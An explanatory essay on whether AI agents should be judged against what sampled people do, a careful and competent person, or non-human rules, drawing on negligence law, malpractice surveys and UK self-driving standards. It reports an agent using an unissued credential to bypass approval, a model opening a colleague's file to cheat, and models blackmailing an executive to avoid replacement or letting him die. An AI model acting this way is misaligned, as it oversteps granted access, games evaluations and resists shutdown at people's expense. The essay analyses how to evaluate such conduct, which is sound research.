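# Judging AI agents by what people would have done in the same situation

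## What it means to judge an AI agent by what people would have done

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, sending messages or driving, rather than only answering questions. Agents sometimes cut corners, use access that nobody gave them or injure someone, and judging such an act requires something to compare it with. One option is to establish what a sample of people, called a counterfactual human panel, would have done in the agent's place, and hold the agent to that. Courts have long made a related comparison between people and an imagined "reasonable person", and Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, proposed that AI researchers adopt the same standard for their models. The comparison comes easily because agents can behave like people. Harvard (2026) quotes a researcher who found that agents under similar constraints reproduce the short-sighted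 and biased behaviour "we associate with people".

This example and its numbers are invented. A company tells an AI agent to move its customer records to a new database by a fixed deadline. One step needs a manager's approval, and waiting for it could make the agent miss the deadline. While searching the files, the agent finds a credential (in effect a stored password) that a colleague left behind and that would let it bypass the approval step. The agent uses the credential and finishes on time. Afterwards, the company gives 200 office workers the same brief and watches what they do. Twenty-four use the credential, 130 ask permission, and 46 report that the job cannot be finished on time.

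Of the workers, 12% did what the agent did, 65% asked and 23% reported failure. Someone who wants agents to do what most people do will say the agent did wrong, but someone who only wants agents to stay within the range of normal human behaviour may accept what it did.

Real agents have done something close to this. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from the Center for AI Safety, asked agents to design a protein so that a manager could assess their ability, and planted a leftover job log that named a colleague's file. In one run, Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected and then went looking for the colleague's work. It wrote that it should not look at or copy the file, then opened it in the next step. The researchers counted opening the file as cheating, but not coming across the clue. Likewise, in the credential case, the act to judge is using the password,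 not finding it by accident. Phan and colleagues based their distinction on the common-sense expectations that each assignment sets up, and a human panel would be another way to make it.

### Three things a panel can measure

The company in the invented case ran a conduct panel, meaning it put people in the situation and observed them. This is expensive, and it can't be done for some situations, such as a car about to hit a pedestrian. Cheaper panels exist, but they measure different things.

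Members of a forecast panel hear about the situation and say what they or others would do. Suppose another 200 office workers read a description of the migration job. Only 6 might say they would use the credential themselves, while the panel's average guess might be that 50 in every 200 colleagues would. Members of a judgement panel hear what the agent did and say whether the conduct was acceptable. Perhaps 90 out of 200 say it was, given the deadline.

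These figures are also invented, but real ones need not agree any more closely. Here, 12% of people did the act, 3% say they would do it, people expect 25% of others to do it, and 45% approve of it. The agent looks like an extreme outlier when compared with what people say they would do, but with 45% approval, its choice is one on which decent people split almost evenly. Approval could also be lower than the share of people who act, since plenty of conduct is both common and widely condemned. The claim that "most people would not have done that" therefore means little unless we know which kind of panel it is based on.

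Published research on blame mostly uses the judgement format. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), for example, participants read about a human who set a harmless goal and an AI that used illegal means to reach it, then rated each for blame, causality and foreseeability. Their ratings are evidence of how people assign blame, but they don't measure how many participants would have broken the law themselves if given the same goal.

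### Conduct, ability and rates

Another common way to compare people and AI models is the human baseline, in which researchers measure people's results on a task and compare them with a model's. A baseline for the migration job might record how many workers finished by the deadline and how many records they corrupted. This measures ability but not how the workers finished, so a worker who used the credential could rank first.

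Rane puts intelligent behaviour and reasonable behaviour on separate axes, since a person can have either without the other. On this account, the type of mistake matters as well as the number of mistakes. Researchers who test AI models similarly distinguish capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). These need different scoring because more ability is normally better, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. In the credential case, an agent would be dangerous if it took every shortcut, but useless if it asked permission before opening each file. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore gives each test item both a lower and an upper bound.

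It also matters whether we are judging one act or a rate over many runs. The company saw its agent use the credential once. Over 1,000 runs, the same agent might use it in 120, which matches the office workers' rate, or in 600, which is five times their rate. A single observed use is more likely to come from an agent with the higher rate, but it doesn't rule out the lower one. Claude Opus 5, for example, read the colleague's file, but Phan and colleagues found that the model tried to cheat in 25% of its runs on the protein task when running in its developer's own software, so it left the file alone in most of those runs.

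Averaged across the benchmark's ten categories, the cheating rates of nine agents ranged from 11% to 78%. A single agent's rate can also vary widely between situations. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every run of an office-work task and in 2% of its runs at board games. A panel's rate should therefore be compared with an agent's rate in the same kind of situation.

The percentages for people and for models also count different things. The 200 office workers are 200 different people who each act once. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports on 20,111 agents, but it counts every live session of a model as one agent, and all the sessions came from six models. (Its agents could also report failure, as 46 of the workers did, by writing "ABORT" and explaining that the task was impossible as specified.) If 12% of people use a credential, those people have acted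 differently from the rest, whereas a model that uses it in 12% of its sessions has both used it and not used it. Comparing the percentages can't settle whether the two cases deserve the same verdict, because that is a moral question.

### How negligence law uses the reasonable person

Lawyers have been judging conduct against that of a hypothetical person for longer than anyone else, mainly in negligence law, which deals with careless injury. In the United States, injured people bear the cost of their injuries by default, as Jaeger explains in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), and a negligence claim is the most common legal way to shift that cost to someone else. The injured person must show that they were injured, that the defendant had a duty to act with care, that the defendant breached that duty, and that the breach caused the injury.

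The judge usually decides whether a duty existed. As a general rule, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm to others must take reasonable care. The credential case would fit awkwardly into a real lawsuit because nobody was hurt, but the law's method of judging still applies to it. The standard of care is the level of care the law requires in a given situation, and a defendant who falls below it has breached the duty.

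Courts find that level by turning to the reasonable person, an imagined person whose conduct the law uses to decide whether someone was careless. *The Many Faces of the Reasonable Person* (Gardner, 2015) quotes the classic definition from an English case, *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), that negligence is failing to do something a reasonable man would do, or doing something he would not. The defendant's own limitations are mostly no excuse. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), which Rane retells, a man built a haystack at the edge of his land and ignored his neighbour's repeated warnings about fire. The haystack caught fire and burned down the neighbour's property. The man pleaded that he was not intelligent enough to have foreseen this, but the court still held him to the standard. Breach also doesn't depend on a guilty state of mind, which makes the idea easier to apply to software.

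In American negligence cases, a jury typically decides what the reasonable person would have done, with very little guidance. California's standard instruction, which Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues cite in *The Nature of Reasonableness* (2025), tells jurors to decide "how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the party's situation. In practice, jurors hear what somebody did and say whether it was good enough, so a jury is much closer to a judgement panel than to a conduct panel, even though the instruction is worded like a request for a forecast. Gardner argues that the reasonable person is simply the justified person, and that by invoking him, the law leaves whoever applies the standard to decide what is justified. The standard is therefore only as good as the standards of the people who apply it, and it reflects their prejudices.

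British judges have considered something much like a forecast panel and rejected it. The traditional British name for the reasonable person is "the man on the Clapham omnibus", after a London bus route. In a 2014 judgment, which Tobia and colleagues quote, the UK Supreme Court said it would be misconceived to call actual passengers to testify about how they would have acted. Even if a party could prove that its witnesses were reasonable men, their evidence would be "beside the point", because the court itself applies the legal standard. Such a court would be unlikely to welcome a company that brought its 200 office workers to testify.

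There is also a well-known attempt to replace the imagined person with a calculation. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge had sunk in New York Harbor with nobody aboard to call for help, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have posted someone there. He compared three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P), and the size of the harm (L). Under the Hand formula, omitting a precaution is careless if

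B < P × L

Suppose that waiting for approval in the credential case would cost the company $200 in lost time, and that skipping approval adds a 1% chance of corrupting the customer records, which would cost $50,000 to repair. Then B is $200 and P × L is 0.01 × $50,000, or $500, so skipping approval was careless. If the repair would cost only $10,000, P × L falls to $100 and skipping approval would not be careless under the formula.

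This calculation doesn't use the 24, the 130 or the 46. The formula also adds up costs and benefits without regard to who bears them, so a $500 precaution is not worth taking to prevent an expected loss of $1 to each of 499 people. Jaeger notes that lawyers can rarely put numbers on all three quantities, and cites critics who doubt that the formula has played much part in most jury decisions. Still, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, lists the three quantities as the primary factors in deciding whether someone took reasonable care.

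Behind these devices lies an old disagreement over what "reasonable" means. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, sorts the theories into three groups:

- On the statistical view, reasonable conduct is what people commonly do.
- On the prescriptive view, reasonable conduct is what people ought to do.
- On the hybrid view, reasonableness depends on both what is common and what is ideal.

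Scholars often trace the statistical view to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote of "a certain average of conduct", although Tobia reads Holmes as closer to a hybrid. Most modern theorists hold some form of the prescriptive view, but they disagree about what determines how people ought to act. Some say it is costs and benefits, as in the Hand formula, while others say it is a community's values, equal freedom or virtue. Miller and Perry argue in *The Reasonable Person* (2012) that only such normative definitions are logically acceptable. Tobia defends the hybrid view, and in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* (2026) he reads the experiments on ordinary usage as favouring it.

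If 150 of the 200 office workers had used the credential, anyone who holds the statistical view would have to call the agent's act reasonable. On the prescriptive view, that number would not by itself change the judgment. On the hybrid view, it would count in the agent's favour without deciding the matter.

### The three positions and where they part

An AI agent can be judged by one of three kinds of standard. The first is what people actually do, as measured in a sample, so the behaviour of the 200 office workers would set the standard. The second is what a careful and competent person would do, however many real people fall short of it. British law takes this approach to self-driving vehicles. The third is a standard that does not come from human conduct at all. For example, a rule that agents must never use a credential that nobody issued to them would bind the agent even if all 200 workers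 had used the password.

The positions part on five points:

1. What "reasonable" means to ordinary people, who sit on juries and would sit on panels.
2. What counts as the same situation, when the agent and the office worker differ in speed, knowledge and what they stand to lose.
3. Whether panels reveal real conduct, or only what people say about it.
4. How much people differ, and whether an act that 12% of them would commit falls inside or outside the line.
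5. Whether people want one standard for humans and machines in the first place.

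## The case for using what a sample of people actually does

The first position is that an agent should be judged against what people in its place actually do. In its strongest form, this means that before anyone calls an agent's act reckless or sinister, somebody should find out how often people do the same thing in the same situation. If the agent does it no more often than they do, it has met the standard we hold each other to. Someone can hold this position without believing that whatever people do is right. Few companies, for example, would sack an office worker for a lapse that most of the office would have committed.

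Somebody has to do the migration job. Suppose an agent uses stray credentials in 5% of its runs (another invented figure) while the office workers use them 12% of the time. If the company judges the agent only against a standard of perfection, it may withdraw the agent and give the job back to its staff without seeing that this will increase the misuse of credentials.

A panel also replaces guesswork about what a decent worker would have done. Without data, the person guessing is a judge, or a developer who writes and marks the test and has a stake in the result. Either may be badly wrong about how people ordinarily behave.

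A panel can also help show whether the fault lies in the agent or in its situation. Suppose the agent uses the credential in 60% of its runs. If 12% of people do the same, something about the agent needs fixing. If 55% of people do, the deadline and the unguarded password probably explain most of the agent's behavior, and a company that retrained the agent but left the password unguarded could expect the same trouble from the next worker, human or AI.

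### Measured conduct in medical cases

American malpractice law has come close to this position. For much of the twentieth century, courts judged doctors by custom, meaning what physicians in good standing ordinarily did (Nikolic, *Regarded as Competent*, 2026). Most other defendants could not rely on custom in this way, since courts generally treat it as informative but not decisive.

Under a custom standard, a case can depend on what doctors actually do. Courts have traditionally learned this from expert witnesses, who are doctors speaking from training and memory. In *Statistics, Not Experts*, Meadow and Sunstein (2001) proposed that courts should instead rely on data about what doctors do wherever such data exist. They compared the experts' account of ordinary practice with hospital records.

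One example is bacterial meningitis in children, which doctors treat with antibiotics, generally the sooner the better. Lawsuits often depend on whether a hospital took too long. At a research meeting in 1990, specialists filled in a questionnaire estimating the median time before a child who arrived at their own emergency room with suspicious symptoms would receive antibiotics. The median estimate was 46 minutes among 54 emergency specialists and 80 minutes among 23 infectious-disease specialists. In the records of 93 children treated at two university hospitals in Chicago, the median time was 120 minutes.

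An emergency specialist's testimony would therefore make a doctor who took 110 minutes look more than twice as slow as normal, even though the typical child in Chicago waited longer. The specialists weren't working for either side of a lawsuit, so the error didn't come from lawyers choosing favorable witnesses. They were describing their own hospitals, which may have been faster than the two in Chicago. But that explanation is less likely because 200 published cases from South Carolina and California had medians of 114 to 126 minutes.

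A second study used a larger sample and found a bigger gap. Steroids given to a woman in premature labour reduce breathing problems in the baby, but obstetricians were slow to adopt them. For *Statistics, Not Memories* (2003), Sunstein, Meadow and Bell sent 1,000 questionnaires to obstetricians across the United States and got 302 back. They asked what share of obstetricians had used steroids in a typical case in certain past years, and whether the respondent had personally done so. They then compared the answers with published reports on tens of thousands of infants.

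| Year | Actual use in published reports | Respondents' estimate for all obstetricians | Respondents who said they used steroids themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 8% | 31% | 68% |
| 1990 | 20% | 56% | 88% |
| 1995 | 52% | 78% | 99% |

Consider a hypothetical lawsuit over a birth in 1990 in which the obstetrician gave no steroids. The respondents' recollection would put her in the minority, but according to the published data, obstetricians gave no steroids in about 80% of cases.

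The comparison is imperfect because the questionnaire described an ideal case, whereas some real mothers miss a treatment that their doctor meant to give. Sunstein and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that by 2000 almost every obstetrician wanted to use steroids. About three-quarters of mothers received them that year, so the correction treats 75% as the maximum. The adjusted figure for 1990 is then 20/75, or 27%, which is still less than half of what the respondents recalled. The respondents may also have been unusually early users, which could explain part of the last column but not why they were so wrong about everyone else.

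Both studies compare experts' beliefs with real treatment, so the hospital records work much like a conduct panel, without the need to recruit anyone. The studies also give a reason to distrust forecast panels, because panel members can misjudge their own behavior as well as other people's.

Records don't exist for every situation, so researchers in Iowa surveyed doctors about particular lawsuits instead. In early surveys, they described three closed malpractice cases and asked whether the patient should have gone to a specialist. Of the primary care doctors who replied, 47%, 78% and 88% in the three cases would have made a different decision from the defendant. Most respondents, including those whose own choice was unusual, assumed that other doctors would choose as they did. A single expert witness with unusual habits may therefore sincerely tell a court that those habits are normal.

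*An Alternative Method of Determining Standard of Care* (Graber, Hartz and colleagues, 2005) describes the first such survey that a lawyer commissioned and used to resolve a case. A 35-year-old woman had died in hospital from a perforated ulcer, and the lawyer suing her doctor paid for the survey. The researchers summarised her medical records up to a few hours before her death and left out the outcome. They sent the summary to 16 academic family doctors and to 20 community doctors drawn at random from a list of 234 in similar towns. All 16 academics and 18 of the community doctors replied. All of the academics and 89% of the community doctors who replied judged the care below standard. Every community doctor who replied said they would have ordered a scan or a surgical consultation on admission, and the defendant had ordered neither.

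The defence asked to mediate at the first hearing, which is extremely rare so early in a malpractice claim. The plaintiff's lawyer thought the strength of the survey had influenced the decision, but this is one lawyer's impression of one case. The survey evidence was also unusually one-sided. In four other actual cases that Graber and colleagues mention, between 37% and 62% of the doctors surveyed found the care reasonable, and it is unclear what a court should do with a panel that splits about evenly.

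In the terms used here, the questionnaire combined a forecast panel (what would you have ordered?) with a judgement panel (how good was the care?). It was cheap, at $900 in payments to doctors, but small. Graber and colleagues planned for about 16 replies, which gives a standard error, in the worst case, of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 16) = 0.125

so the survey result should fall within about 25 percentage points of the true figure 95% of the time. That is enough to tell 89% from half, but it would be useless in a close case. The same arithmetic applies to the office workers. If 24 of 200 use the credential, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or about 2.3 points, so the true rate among such workers probably lies somewhere between 7% and 17%. An agent with a rate of 15% could not be called worse than people on that evidence.

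This precedent carries less weight today than it did in 2001. According to Nikolic, a new *Restatement* on medical malpractice defines the standard as care that similar professionals regard as competent, and treats customary practice as evidence of that standard. But the *Restatement* isn't binding, and New York's highest court has called customary practice the "touchstone" of malpractice analysis. Doctors seem to like being judged by custom. *Determining the standard of care in medical malpractice* (2002) reports on a focus group of 13 doctors and 7 lawyers in which the doctors preferred it to a standard based on what a reasonable physician would have done. This fits the idea that people find it fair to be held to no higher standard than their peers, although the doctors had an obvious interest in the answer.

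Meadow and Sunstein's proposal still applies after the change in the law, because it never depended on custom being decisive. A court that gives ordinary practice any weight needs to know what that practice is.

### A blackmail experiment with no human group

AI developers run many tests in which ordinary human conduct would be relevant. The best-known example came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in June 2025. Its researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an agent that monitored email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex's instructions were to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was moving to a more global strategy, that an executive called Kyle would replace Alex with another system that day, and that Kyle was having an affair. Alex could threaten to expose the affair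 unless Kyle called off the replacement.

Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 79% for DeepSeek-R1, but only 15% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick didn't blackmail him at all until a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%. Anthropic called this behaviour "agentic misalignment" and said it had seen no evidence of it in real deployments.

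The experiment did have a control condition. The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its goal clashed with the company's. Either factor alone could lead to harmful behaviour, and the models showed none when both were absent. So pressure made a difference, but comparing the models with themselves without pressure can't show whether people would have resisted any better. Anthropic compared the models to a trusted employee who turns against the company, but gave no figure for how many trusted employees would do so in Alex's position.

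This matters because the researchers built the situation to leave no other way out. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would share his views. The researchers had a sound reason for this design, since it channelled any misbehaviour into one act that they could count and compare across models, but it also made the scenario easy to criticise.

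In an online discussion of the study, one critic wrote that "many sane humans would do the same". On this view, the scenario is a thought experiment that makes blackmail as appealing as possible, and calling the result misalignment is like giving a model the trolley problem (in which diverting a runaway tram kills one person to save several) and reporting that it chose murder. A researcher who defended the study agreed that many humans would resort to blackmail, but said they would do so only to save themselves. He argued that self-preservation is fine in a person but frightening in an AI, and pointed to the runs with no clash of goals, in which the model had nothing to protect except its own continued operation.

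Both sides therefore agreed about what people would do, but neither had measured it. Commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, also relied on an imagined human. It quoted a model's private reasoning about using Kyle's "sensitive personal situation" and argued that any court would find intent if a human extortionist had written the same words. That is probably right, but it concerns how a court would classify the act, not how many people would commit it. "Many" could mean 5% of people or 70%, and the critic's complaint is much stronger if it means 70%.

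*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) gives this kind of complaint a scientific basis. The paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reviews research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, and compares it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee Nim would learn to talk. When he recorded and counted every exchange, he found that trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it, and the field collapsed soon after he published. Earlier researchers had collected impressive anecdotes without asking how often such signs would occur by chance.

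Summerfield and colleagues find a similar gap in studies of scheming. Many compare a model with perfect behaviour, but a model can fall short of that because of an oddly worded prompt or randomness. In one study, for example, models played chess against a strong program, and the researchers counted certain unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, although such a move may just be a bad one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless setting, such as conflicting instructions about which of two desserts to choose. If the model wavers there too, its wavering between finishing a task and shutting down may show only that it handles contradictory instructions badly. They also criticise the blackmail scenario, which ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and so provides little evidence of how often a model would resort to blackmail in a less contrived setting.

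They call for control conditions in general, and a human group is only one kind. The dessert test would show whether the menacing story matters to the model, while a human panel would show whether the pressure in the story also affects people. A researcher could run either without the other, but would need the human panel to support the claim that anyone would have done the same.

### The 2026 replication and the human run that is still missing

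In 2026, independent researchers repeated the experiment with 22 models from nine developers. They added different instructions, such as telling the model that a compliance team would review its actions or that nobody would. They also tested some of the models in two further scenarios, one where the model could leak confidential documents and one where it could cancel an emergency call and leave an executive to die. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7) took the harmful action in 0–1% of runs under every condition they faced. DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed in 94% of runs, leaked in 98% and let the executive die in 100%. Instructing it not to jeopardise human safety lowered its blackmail rate only to 73%.

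The high rates of 2025 therefore don't apply to these newer models. The results also count against the simplest version of the critic's argument. If the same emails produce a rate of 0% in one model and 94% in another, the situation alone doesn't explain the behaviour. The situation may still tempt a large share of people, in which case the newest models behave better than we do.

Some of the improvement may come from models recognising the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often described the scenario as an attempt at manipulation before it refused. Such recognition is usually a reason to distrust a low score, but a human panel would have a similar problem, since volunteers know they are in a study.

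As of December 2026, no one is known to have run the blackmail scenario with people. The nearest comparison is *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a game in which the player is a human-resources officer handling awkward workplace situations by email. A model scored more than 600 emails from people and models against a rubric for each scenario. People scored lower than the models, whose emails were more formal and more empathetic.

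This shows that researchers can put people and models in the same office scenario and compare what they do. But the game tests tact, and nobody in it has to choose between failing at a job and committing a crime. Scoring is also difficult. Nguyen and colleagues found that stronger judge models agreed with each other more and favored subtler messages, and that their shared preferences might differ from people's. A blackmail panel would be easier to score, because it is easier to judge whether someone made a threat than whether an email was tactful.

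Other recent tests involve people at a different stage. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) put 24 models through 904 scenarios in which good behaviour has a downside, such as having to admit an embarrassing error, and used human judges to check an AI's scoring. Agreement with the judges supports the scores but doesn't show how many of the judges would have admitted the error themselves. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) instead looks for incidents that users report in public posts. Its scoring rules exclude behaviour that the user engineered through the prompt, unless the AI went further than the prompt did. These rules are meant to separate the model's contribution from the situation's, but they rely on the scorer's judgement, whereas a panel would measure how often people act the same way in that situation.

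A human version of the blackmail test wouldn't be hard to sketch. Temporary workers could monitor a fictional company's inbox, learn that their contract ends at five o'clock, and discover the same affair, with the same lack of other options. An ethics board might object to the deception, and people would probably dispute the result because losing a week's work is not the same as being shut down. Even a rough figure for how many workers resort to blackmail would be better than the intuition both sides of the argument have relied on so far.

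### Rane's reasonable person

Rane's proposal is the most explicit of those that would judge AI models by human conduct, and it goes beyond counting how many people would do the same thing. Researchers would test models for reasonable conduct as they now test for accuracy, because models increasingly work in areas where human behaviour has set the norm. For each mistake, they would ask whether a person could have understood it, worked around it and limited the damage.

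Rane also extends the standard to the people who deploy a model. In a 1949 case, a company had a young man clean its coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lighted heater. A rat soaked in gasoline ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back in, and the machine exploded. Nobody could have foreseen the rat, but the court held the company liable because an explosion was the kind of accident to expect. By the same reasoning, a company that deploys a model known for erratic behaviour can't excuse itself by saying that nobody predicted the particular failure. A panel's rate for the agent's act would not settle whether the company was at fault, because deploying the agent at all may have been careless.

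Rane departs most clearly from counting what people do by saying that the reasonable person is not the average person. The average driver may occasionally text at the wheel, but the reasonable person would not, so a survey in which most drivers admitted to texting would excuse nobody. Rane also treats the human standard as a minimum. Algorithms that help the police, for example, should face at least the limits that bind human officers, and ideally many more. In closed settings, such as playing Go or predicting how proteins fold, the whole value of a model may lie in doing what no person would.

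One of Rane's cases shows why a count alone can't settle how to interpret a word. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the US Supreme Court considered whether someone "carries" a gun by keeping it in a car. The majority searched newspaper databases and found that about a third of the relevant uses of the word went beyond carrying on one's person, which it took as support for the broader meaning. The dissent replied that the other two-thirds must then support the narrower meaning. The justices had the same number but disagreed about what share was enough. Rane then asks whether a reading could be reasonable if only 1 person in 100 would adopt it, and leaves the question open.

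Rane still wants assessments of reasonableness to be "empirically grounded in data from both humans and models", though not reduced to a single score. The panel is then an input to the judgement. Treating it that way is also the best answer to the most common philosophical objection to the first position.

### Getting an "ought" from an "is"

The charge is that the position derives what ought to happen from what does happen. The fact that 12% of office workers used the credential does not imply anything about what an agent should do. The charge succeeds against anyone who says that common conduct is right because it is common, but holders of the position have two ways to avoid saying that.

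What the panel did can serve as evidence. If 88% of workers facing the same deadline found an alternative to using the credential, then ordinary people could clearly see and take one, and it is hard to argue that the agent had no choice. If nearly everyone used the credential, perhaps the approval step was pointless, or people in that position couldn't see the risk. Either would bear on whether the act was wrong, but wouldn't settle it. Sunstein and colleagues argue similarly that courts may demand more than ordinary care in medicine, but should do so with an accurate idea of what ordinary care is.

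Evidence of this kind can mislead. Nikolic describes a worry that doctors who fear lawsuits will practise "defensive" medicine by ordering extra procedures, which then become customary and raise the legal standard, leading doctors to order still more. Conduct that people adopted because of a standard is poor evidence that the standard is right. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) objects more broadly that aligning AI systems with observed human behaviour may build human biases and limits into them. The paper objects to using such observations to shape a system before deployment, whereas a company could consult a panel after an incident without training its agent to imitate the panel. But the two uses would be hard to keep separate for long, because developers tend to train for the tests that their models must pass.

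The other way is to treat the panel's behavior as a minimum standard, so that an agent must do at least as well as people and may have to do better. The "ought" then comes from a separate moral premise, that nobody should replace a worker with something that behaves worse, and the panel's results only determine where the minimum is set. An agent that uses the credential in 12% of its runs would meet that minimum, but the company could still forbid the act altogether.

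This version is much easier to defend, but it can only be used to fault an agent that does worse than people, not to determine how much better than people an agent should be. If people given the blackmail scenario chose blackmail even 5% of the time, the newest models in the 2026 replication would already be well below that rate, and deciding whether 1% is acceptable would require another standard.

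## The case for a careful and competent human instead of a sample

One way to supply that other standard is to compare the agent with a careful and competent person. On this view, the agent should do what that person would have done in its place, even if most real people would have fallen short. The company with the migration job would ask what a conscientious database administrator does on finding a stray password, instead of counting how many of its 200 office workers used the credential. The administrator would presumably report the password and wait for approval.

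Preferring the standard of a careful and competent human doesn't require a low opinion of ordinary workers. A sample of real conduct includes people's bad days, which we forgive partly because nobody knows how to get rid of them. An agent has a weaker claim to the same allowance because software doesn't get tired or drunk, and its developer can often address the causes of its lapses.

### Tugs without radios

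Courts had to deal with low common standards long before AI agents existed. The leading American case is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Learned Hand wrote the opinion, fifteen years before he set out his formula. In March 1928, the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were each towing three coal barges up the coast to New York. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow sank. Neither tug had a proper radio receiver, so the masters missed two weather reports that might have persuaded them to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater.

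Plenty of other tugs had no radio either. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but denied that common prudence is ever the measure of it, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices. He wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The court didn't have to condemn the entire trade, though people often remember the case that way, because some tug owners had fitted receivers and Hand sided with them.

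Other people's conduct still mattered a great deal to the outcome. Four other tows were on the same route that day. Their masters received the morning report or something like it, and all four put in at the breakwater. Hand remarked that courts rarely get the opinion of impartial experts "confirmed by their own conduct at the time". In effect he had a conduct panel of four, although its members were not independent, since the later masters were partly copying the first. He also had something like a forecast panel. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have put in if he had heard the evening report. The master of the *Hooper* said he would have turned back, but Hand gave his answer less weight because the question had called the report a "storm warning".

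So the court used what masters actually did to decide what a master should do once he has the forecast, but refused to use it to excuse masters who had no means of getting one. The same distinction would apply to an AI agent. If careful workers who can reach the manager nearly always ask for permission, that is good evidence of what an agent should do. But if an agent had no way to reach the manager, its developer couldn't defend it by pointing out that no other developer provides one.

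### The UK Supreme Court and the bidders' evidence

British law gives less weight to what people actually do. In *Healthcare at Home Limited v The Common Services Agency*, Lord Reed (2014) said that passengers on the Clapham omnibus should not be called as witnesses to establish how a reasonable person would have acted. The case involved a company that had lost a contract to supply medical services to Scottish health authorities. The company complained that the criteria for choosing a winner were unclear, and called witnesses who had understood them differently from the successful bidder.

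The legal test was how a "reasonably well-informed and normally diligent" bidder would have read the criteria. The company argued that its witnesses were such bidders, so their evidence settled the matter. Lord Reed held that the court had to decide this itself, by putting itself in the position of the imagined bidder. Some of his reasons are specific to public contracts, where bidders need equal treatment and disputes have to end quickly. But he made the point about the reasonable man in general terms, reasoning that the reasonable man is a way of describing a legal standard.

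He allowed one exception, which is that a court may need evidence about the circumstances in which it applies the standard. If 180 of the 200 office workers had never noticed the approval step, their employer could perhaps use that to show that the step was easy to miss, but could not use it to show that a reasonable worker would have skipped it.

### Bolam and Bolitho

When English courts judge professionals, they consider what other practitioners think, but only responsible ones with the relevant skill. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a psychiatric patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. The doctor had given him no muscle relaxant, and doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in that field accepts as proper,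 and the jury found for the hospital.

A profession could then excuse its own bad practice. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that a judge may reject a body of expert opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis, but it expected this to be rare. The claim in *Bolitho* concerned a small boy who suffered brain damage after his breathing failed, and it did not succeed.

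Unlike a headcount, the *Bolam* test counts only the opinions of responsible practitioners with defensible reasons, but it doesn't require a majority to agree. In the American surveys, between 37% and 62% of doctors found the care reasonable, which left it unclear what a court should do with a divided panel. Under *Bolam*, even 37% would ordinarily protect the doctor if they met that condition. Holding people to an above-average standard therefore doesn't always condemn more conduct than a majority vote would.

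Under this test, the 12% of office workers who used the credential would be weak evidence in the agent's favor. To count, they would have to know how to run a database migration and regard the shortcut as proper practice, but many people who cut corners know that they are doing so. The workers would also need a reason why a company that requires a manager's approval should accept going without it.

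### Britain's test for self-driving vehicles

British transport law applies this idea to machines most fully. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a human in control or keeping watch. In judging this, the Secretary of State for Transport must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. Ministers must frame these principles with the aim of making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

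The phrase "careful and competent" comes from motoring law. A person in Britain commits the offence of careless driving by falling below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, and it is no defence that many others drive as badly. The civil courts are equally strict. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner on her third lesson to the standard of a qualified driver.

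The choice of this standard for machines took years. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which advise on law reform, had asked the public about three candidates. A self-driving vehicle could be

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver,
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or
- safer, overall, than the average human driver.

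Everyone who replied wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The Commissions left the choice of standard to ministers. When the government then proposed the competent and careful driver, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

*Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation the Department for Transport published in June, includes a draft statement of safety principles. The draft statement sets the standard at a careful and competent human driver, and explains that this is higher than average because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted and people who can drive well but don't always bother. Members of the public who discussed the standard in workshops accepted it more readily once they understood this.

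The department considered setting a standard above careful and competent driving but decided against it. Nobody had defined one, and many of the behaviours people suggested for it were ones they also suggested for careful and competent driving. A higher British standard would also add requirements beyond international rules, which could delay vehicles that might save lives.

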